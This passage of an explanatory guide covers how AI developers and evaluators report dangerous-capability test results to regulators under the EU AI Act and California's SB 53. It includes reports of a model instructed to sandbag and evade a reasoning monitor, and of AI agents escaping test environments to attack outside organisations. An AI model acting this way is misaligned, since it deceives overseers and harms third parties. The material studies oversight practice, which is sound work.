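# How Evaluators Report Dangerous AI Capabilities to Regulators

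## The documents, their authors and their readers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as planning an attack with a biological agent or breaking into a computer network. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations or capability evaluations, measure what a model can do when the tester tries to draw out its best performance, which may be much more than ordinary users see. Government institutes and private organisations run them too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes these evaluations as a key part of the companies' own safety policies, the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose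 AI.

Regulators who have to act on evaluation results usually read them in a document that describes in words what the model could help someone do. To write that description, someone has to decide what each score means, how far it applies outside the test, and how much danger it implies.

### Six stages from test to decision

A 2026 evaluation shows the six stages of the path: test, score, finding, capability claim, risk judgement and decision. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

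The test was a simulated company network that AISI named "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI had to make all of these choices, which affect the test's difficulty, before it had any score.

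Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Someone who sees only the first number may think the model usually fails, while the second suggests that it usually completes most of the steps. Even a score reported without commentary therefore depends on a choice about what to count.

AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the simulation from start to finish. The next best, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Someone has to judge whether such comparisons are fair. Opus 4.6 had ten runs and the same token budget as Mythos Preview, but several other models had only five runs at the full budget, and two older ones, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had a budget of only 10 million tokens. More tokens generally brought more progress, so the lower budget may have held the older models back.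 The effect was probably small for GPT-4o, whose curve flattens early in a later AISI chart accompanying The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

AISI extended its findings from the simulation to real systems when it wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The words "at least" make this a minimum, which is appropriate because performance was still rising at the test's budget limit. AISI also limited the claim to weakly defended targets, adding that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Another author could have used the same "3 of 10" result to make the much larger claim that the model "can take over corporate networks".

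Readers need to interpret a failed test with the same care. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test gave little evidence about the industrial part. For that reason, AISI declined to conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who had read the first result as a lasting limit on this family of models would soon have been wrong, although the later result does not prove that the earlier version could have solved it.

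The risk judgement also depends on factors that the simulation did not measure: who will have the model, which safeguards will restrict them, how many real networks are as weakly defended as the simulated one, and whether defenders will get the model first. AISI says little about these factors in its post. It says that more models with these abilities are likely and urges organisations to apply security updates, control access and keep logs, but it does not estimate how likely an attack is.

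Anthropic itself decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Its system card attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, and says the company is instead using the model in a defensive security programme with a limited set of partners. AISI's test could not have prompted the decision, because Anthropic announced the model and the restriction on 7 April 2026, before AISI published. It is also unclear whether the decision changed any release plan, since Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the company had never formally planned a general release of this version.

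Similar scores can also lead to different decisions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and OpenAI launched it. Anthropic later released Mythos Preview's successor in two configurations of the same underlying model. According to the system card, Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. A score for the underlying model does not cover the safeguards or the users, so a reader has to look for both in the risk judgement.

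### From a two-page card to a family of documents

Most of these results appear in a public document that grew out of a much shorter one, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a record of one to two pages to every machine learning model they release. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues were worried that models performed worse for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, had made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and people had discovered this only after the systems were in use. The card would therefore break test results down by group and state what the model was for. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

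Mitchell and colleagues listed policymakers among the model card's readers, but the card mainly helped people decide whether a model suited a purpose. It had no heading for what a malicious user might do with the model. The closest heading was "out-of-scope uses", which Mitchell and colleagues modelled partly on warning labels on food and toys.

The format spread quickly, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards. Frontier developers also began using it to report tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and "system card" became the common label. Strictly, a model card describes a model and a system card describes the product built around it, but the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice either kind often covers both. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, is described as a model card in its introduction. The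 distinction does not matter for readers of capability claims.

System cards have also grown longer. The card for Mythos Preview fills 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it did not offer commercially, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Earlier cards helped customers choose a model, but this one explained a model to people who could not obtain it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a 59-page supplement, "Alignment Risk Update", that Anthropic published with the card. By 2026, a reader could face several documents about one model, each with its own purpose.

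| Document | Author | Main reader | Timing | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Anyone, from customers to officials | With a model's release or announcement | Yes |
| Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") | Developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office | Around market entry, with later updates | Not in full; sometimes a summary |
| Risk report | Developer | Its own leadership and outside readers | Periodic, or beside a major new model | If the developer publishes it |
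| Safety case | Usually the developer | Whoever must accept the risk | Before the decision it supports | No general rule |
| Outside evaluator's report | Third-party evaluator | Developer, regulator or public | Before or after release | Depends on the evaluator and its agreements |

The Model Report is the only document in the table written mainly for a regulator. Its terms appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code. Developers of the most advanced models can use the Code, which is voluntary, to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory writes the report before placing a model on the market and must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model enters the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can provide a shorter interim report by then and the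 full report up to 15 business days later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the rule more strictly, as submission before release. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator can read the full evidence on it. The Code also calls for the report to be updated at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

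A risk report has a wider scope than a system card. It assesses the overall risk from a developer's models, so it covers safeguards and the company's practices as well as test scores. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer can present one in a Model Report, a risk report or a separate document.

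Outside evaluators' reports can reach a regulator through the developer. Under the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office any available reports from the independent evaluators who tested its model, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators still control the publication of their findings, and the developer does not endorse those findings by passing them on. The AI Office may therefore receive conflicting accounts of the same model from the developer and the evaluators.

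### Who can demand answers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers of the four public bodies that matter most here. The Commission may request a developer's documentation under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of that part of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also evaluate a model directly and request access to it, including the source code, and that a developer that refuses faces a fine. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how the Commission conducts evaluations and what technical access developers must provide.

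SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In an extract included in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, the legislature reasons that the major developers had already set up safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory and standardised.

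AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce, test models by agreement with the developers. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter remarked that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce", while praising its success in hiring technical staff. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, with evaluations going back to November 2023.

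Legal power and access to models do not always go together. In May 2026, some three months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to the model, while AISI had already tested it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* contrasts this with OpenAI's unprompted offer to give the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Since August the Commission has been able to back a request with the threat of a fine, while an institute that works by agreement still depends on developers' willingness to give it access.

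### What outsiders can see

Most submissions to regulators are confidential. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office under the Code. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. When the Code was nearly final, civil society groups and academics complained that the last draft had limited the public transparency measures, in a statement summarised in MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). Searches up to October 2026 found no published copy of a submitted Model Report, though one may exist.

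A dispute under another EU law gives some idea of how a request for a full Model Report might go. The Commission refused public access to a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. In a decision of 7 May 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration. But part of the reasoning was that the Act requires such reports to become public eventually, as The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* noted. The Code guarantees the public only a summary of a Model Report, so a person who asked for the full text would have a weaker argument.

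Most knowledge of how evaluators word their findings for regulators comes from public counterparts to those reports, such as system cards, and from leaks, outside reviews and officials' accounts. Officials seldom quote the documents, but their accounts can be informative on a single point. For example, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told lawmakers that her office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos.

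System cards contain far more text, but developers write them for a different reader. McCaslin and colleagues found that public reports frequently omit basic details of method. A Model Report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A detail missing from a system card may well be in the Model Report that the regulator receives. A developer could equally state a conclusion more confidently in one document than in the other, and only the developer and the AI Office can check.

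## Establish what the law requires the report to say

An evaluator who writes for a regulator needs to know which statements the law requires and what may happen if one of them is wrong. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A systemic risk is one that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

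The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns these general duties into a list of contents for the Model Report. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the Code is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find a provider's assessment inadequate even if the report covers every heading. Providers that have not signed the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that they meet them. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

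### The contents of a Model Report

Under the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the signatory first describes the model's architecture, training and capabilities, and how the model differs from the company's others. It also describes the model's "propensities", meaning what the model tends to do, and its "affordances", meaning the tools and access it has. The signatory lists the versions that will reach the market and explains how their risks differ. It also supplies the principles the model should follow, including the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. An evaluator who tested an early version has to state how it relates to the marketed one, or the reader cannot tell which version a score applies to.

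The signatory must also provide "a detailed justification" for judging the systemic risks acceptable, and describe the safety margins it has built in. It must set out the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. In AISI's test of Mythos Preview, for example, performance was still rising at the limit of the token budget. If a developer used such a result to argue that its model could do no more, it would have to list a larger budget as a condition that might overturn the argument. The signatory must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

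The longest part documents the risk analysis. Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and develop scenarios for how each could come about. For every relevant evaluation, the report describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the effort to draw out the model's best performance). It compares the scores with human results, where these exist, and compares scores across model versions and test settings. The signatory must supply five sample outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

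The signatory must explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people will use the model and build it into other products. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This matters for cases like Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where one underlying model reached two groups of users with different safeguards. If a report gave only the risk with safeguards, the AI Office could not tell how much the safeguards reduced it. The signatory must also describe its safeguards' limitations and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

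A signatory must pass on outside evaluators' reports and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify that decision. The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. The last heading covers material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

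A signatory can argue that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, either one that was on the market before the Code appeared or one that has already been through the full process. If the argument succeeds for every identified risk, the signatory need not provide the six-monthly update or publish a summary for that model. Because this argument reduces what the company must later report to the regulator, the evidence for it deserves as much attention as the evidence for a claim about a dangerous ability.

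### What the Code leaves to the provider

The Code specifies the topics a report must cover but leaves most of the standards to the company that signs it. The company sets its own "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger defined at least partly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the level the model has reached. The company then decides which tiers are acceptable, justifies that decision and applies it to its own model.

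The safety margin works in the same way. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of the risk, the assessment of it, and the safeguards. The Code gives examples: a model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have failed to draw out its full ability, similar assessments may have been wrong in the past, and users may get round the safeguards. But the Code doesn't set a number for the margin. If a company sees a 10% success rate on a dangerous task and sets its limit at 20%, a regulator can inspect the margin, but if the company writes only that "our assessment incorporates a substantial safety margin", the AI Office would have to ask what that means before it could say whether the margin was large enough.

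Signatories also choose how to express the size of a risk. They must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another "adequate" format. The Code's own examples include "moderate", a matrix that reads "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, and a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. Two companies with identical evidence could submit "moderate" and "1–5%", both in permitted formats, but later events could provide evidence against only the second estimate.

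The Code sets stricter requirements for test quality. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test, and external validity, meaning the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside it. They must also be reproducible. To show external validity, a signatory might document how the test environment differs from real conditions, as AISI did when it noted that its simulated network had no active defenders. The glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show internal validity, but does not specify a size.

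One recital recognises the role of the precautionary principle where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". This suggests that a signatory would find it hard to argue that a risk is acceptable merely because nobody has measured it. The recital guides interpretation but does not create a separate duty.

Because so much is left to the company, the AI Office depends on what the company reports about itself. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter from three civil society groups objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and argues that the EU should therefore build the capacity to verify them.

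### When the evidence arrives, and when it expires

The AI Office can allow a 15-business-day delay in submitting the full report. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report that covers the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may therefore have a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable without the test data to check it against. A careful author would write the interim justification so that it makes sense without evidence the reader has not yet seen.

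Once complete, the report goes to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It does not stay valid indefinitely. The signatory must update it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, such grounds include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come about;
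- the model has gained new tools, further training or more computing power at the time of use;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred, with this model or a similar one;
- new methods or findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last item means that a sentence in the report can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. If researchers found a much better way to elicit hacking ability, a finding that the model "could not complete the attack" would need to be reassessed. When the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before the change reaches the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. Each update includes a log of what changed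 and why, so officials can see whether a claim became weaker or stronger between versions.

Serious incidents require separate reports with shorter deadlines. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it must file an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. The company can report before it has all the facts, but it must record which ones are missing.

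### The Commission's powers and fines

The enforcement powers that the Commission gained in August 2026 form a sequence, although it need not use them all.

Each request for documents or information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92. According to Lawfare, a formal alert about systemic risk from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts can also trigger an evaluation.

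For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights (the numbers that training has produced) and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with the company or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. If a company reports that its model cannot do something, the regulator may therefore test that claim with better access than most outside evaluators get.

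After a finding, Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concerns about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, lists corrective and risk-mitigation measures among the Commission's significant new powers. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence appears to show an infringement.

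The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond.

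One ground for a fine is that the provider "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This phrase directly follows the words about requests under Article 91, so it plainly covers a false answer to a request. It is less clear whether it also covers a false sentence in a Model Report that a company sends on its own schedule. The Commission might not need to settle this, because it could treat a seriously misleading report as a failure of the underlying duty to assess risk, which is a separate ground for a fine. It could also ask about the sentence in a formal request and judge the answer. Both routes are inferences from the text, and a court may read it differently.

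The Commission has up to five years after the conduct to fine a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the implementing regulation. A request for information restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years. Officials may therefore judge a capability statement from 2026 with knowledge that nobody had when the company wrote it. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

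### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be the date of the first requests if Borak reported them on 26 August.

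One set of questions covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summaries of what they trained on. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

The document's title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, companies that receive a simple request about some other AI products under the AI Office's supervision don't have to answer, although they can be fined for a false answer. Article 101 has no such exemption for providers of general-purpose models, who can be fined for not complying with an Article 91 request.

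After the companies replied, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, who spoke to reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The questions concerned incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

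Her account shows that even under a law against misleading statements, a company can report honestly and still leave the regulator badly informed, because it has not noticed what its own model did. The Commission's follow-up questions partly address this problem. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how each company had since changed its risk assessment. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

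Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the companies in October, so either there was an earlier round or one of the dates is wrong. The case could test how far the Act's exemption for some research activities extends, because the same sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

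### California's SB 53

California requires less detail but makes more of it public. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card, so it often uses one public document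 to inform customers and meet the legal requirement.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. A company that identifies a serious danger of smaller harms could therefore have nothing to report under this heading.

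Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell the Office. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. They cover use that release documents can miss, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, or may never sell it.

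SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the transparency report. It does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

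An author who sincerely believed a false claim acted in good faith, but to qualify for that exception would also have to show that the belief was reasonable. Test records, notes of disagreement and a clear account of the method would help to show this. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

The law also permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare a published sentence with the evidence the developer withheld.

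### Other state laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

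Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, in which an outsider examines a developer's practices so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's word. Two California bills from 2025 also concerned outside review. SB 813 originally proposed letting state-supervised private bodies certify models and giving developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite such bills heavily, so the original texts are a poor guide to current duties.

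| Document | Who receives it | When | Detail | Maximum penalty for a misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; then updates | All relevant evaluation results, methods, samples and a justification | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if a ground in Article 101 applies |
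| Reply to an EU information request | Commission, through the AI Office | By the deadline in the request | Whatever the request specifies | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California transparency report | The public | Before or at release | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
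| New York safety protocols and incident reports | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Information about safety protocols; facts of the incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a big company, the European fine could be hundreds of times larger than the American ones, but that doesn't necessarily make European reports more reliable. The public can read a Californian transparency report and challenge it the day it appears, while a false sentence in a Model Report may come to light only if the AI Office finds it.

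### How liability can shape the wording

Overconfidence is the more obvious legal danger. Suppose a developer tests a model with a small token budget, sees performance still rising at the limit, and writes that the model "cannot attack corporate networks". A user with a larger budget then uses the model to attack one. In California, the developer would have to argue that its statement was reasonable, and its own test results would count against it. In the EU, the Commission could ask whether the developer had been negligent. The developer could instead have written that "the model did not complete the attack in ten attempts with this budget, and more attempts might succeed", which would still have been true after the incident.

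A company takes a different risk when it admits that its model has a dangerous ability. The Code bars a signatory from proceeding unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so a frank account of the ability needs an equally strong account of the safeguards. Officials may also hold the admission against the company. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen suggested industry warnings about dangerous AI could be partly marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In a later lawsuit, a victim's lawyers could cite the admission as proof that the company foresaw the harm.

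One of the Code's recitals offers some protection for reporting a serious incident by recognising that doing so "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The recital does not extend that assurance to a finding in a Model Report that a model has a dangerous ability, although the regulator needs candour about such findings earlier, while there is still time to act on them.

An author who fears both dangers may write vaguely. Someone who writes "The model may provide some assistance in certain circumstances" admits very little and is almost impossible to prove wrong. This is less safe than it looks under European law, which allows fines for "incomplete" information as well as incorrect information. SB 53 does not ban incompleteness as such and requires only summaries in its transparency report, so a vague sentence is probably safer there unless it is misleading.

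The legal texts and Virkkunen's remark are public, but their effect on what companies write is inferred from the incentives, because outsiders cannot compare a first draft with the version the lawyers approved. Those incentives probably favor overstatement. An admission can delay a release or prompt questions within weeks, while an overstatement hurts the company only if somebody later shows it was wrong. A company that wants to launch soon may find the second risk easier to accept, unless the regulator regularly checks claims against the underlying tests.

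## Choose the claim that the test results can support

To avoid both overstatement and vagueness, an author first has to decide what kind of claim the tests support. For each dangerous capability, the author has four main choices.

| Claim | Typical wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | "The model meets the threshold" | Genuine successes at the dangerous task, or something very close to it, that cover every part of the threshold's definition | Whether anyone will use the capability to do harm |
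| The model lacks it (a rule-out claim) | "The model does not reach the threshold" | Failure at something the harm requires, despite a serious effort to help the model succeed, with a margin for what the testers missed | Whether more effort, better tools or a later version would succeed |
| Testing cannot show that the model lacks it | "We cannot rule out the capability" | Results strong enough to undermine a rule-out claim | Whether the model has the capability, and how probable that is |
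| The developer treats the model as having it (a precautionary designation) | "We are treating the model as High" | A stated reason for doubt, and safeguards that match the designation | Whether the model has the capability |

A precautionary designation describes how the developer decided to treat the model, so the description would stay accurate even if later tests proved that the model never had the capability. "We cannot rule it out" describes the evidence, and taken literally it is true of almost any model, because nobody can try every prompt and every tool. The phrase becomes useful to a regulator when the author adds which results caused the doubt.

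### Why one success counts for more than many failures

A single success can establish that a model has a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, to find and exploit unknown flaws in a popular web browser. OpenAI's experts supervised the test but were not allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the test after a day, it would have recorded a failure even though the model had the capability.

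Evaluators have to check successes too. The experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so the first result did not show that Astra could attack the browser people use. They then asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

A model can fail a test repeatedly and still have the capability being tested. If it succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker can keep trying. The testers may also have used poor prompts or too few tools. For this reason, OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that further training or longer runs could reveal more capabilities.

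A model might even fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if the model tried it.

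Some rule-out claims are still reasonable. If a model cannot do an easier task that the harmful one depends on, it probably cannot do the harmful one either. The author has to show that the task is easier and that an attacker could not bypass it. Strait, Anwar and colleagues argue that confidently answering whether AI could increase biological risk requires a sound threat model, which is an account of how the AI would contribute to the harm. Without one, an author cannot tell which test failures matter.

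### The precautionary designations of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both took a precautionary approach in 2025, when their models began to do well on biology tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports trials that measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert testing and several sets of virology questions. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of help its policy associates with "ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

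OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, with two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the product as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help. OpenAI used the same wording about GPT-5 the following month.

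Anthropic lacked proof that the capability was absent, while OpenAI lacked proof that it was present. Both statements would be true whether the chance that the model had the capability was 10% or 90%.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company extended the practice to cybersecurity in February 2026 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in that area. OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Later, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

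Precautionary designations put safeguards in place before anyone has settled the scientific question, which could take years. The drawback for the regulator is that once a company has applied High safeguards, it has little reason to find out whether the model really is High, and the wording can stay the same while the evidence changes. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described Astra's biology designation as precautionary and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change it.

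OpenAI described Astra's capability level inconsistently in the Astra card. In the biology section, it wrote that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", but the summary that opens the same chapter says OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" the High level. An official who read only the summary would think that OpenAI had established the capability.

### Astra's cyber designation

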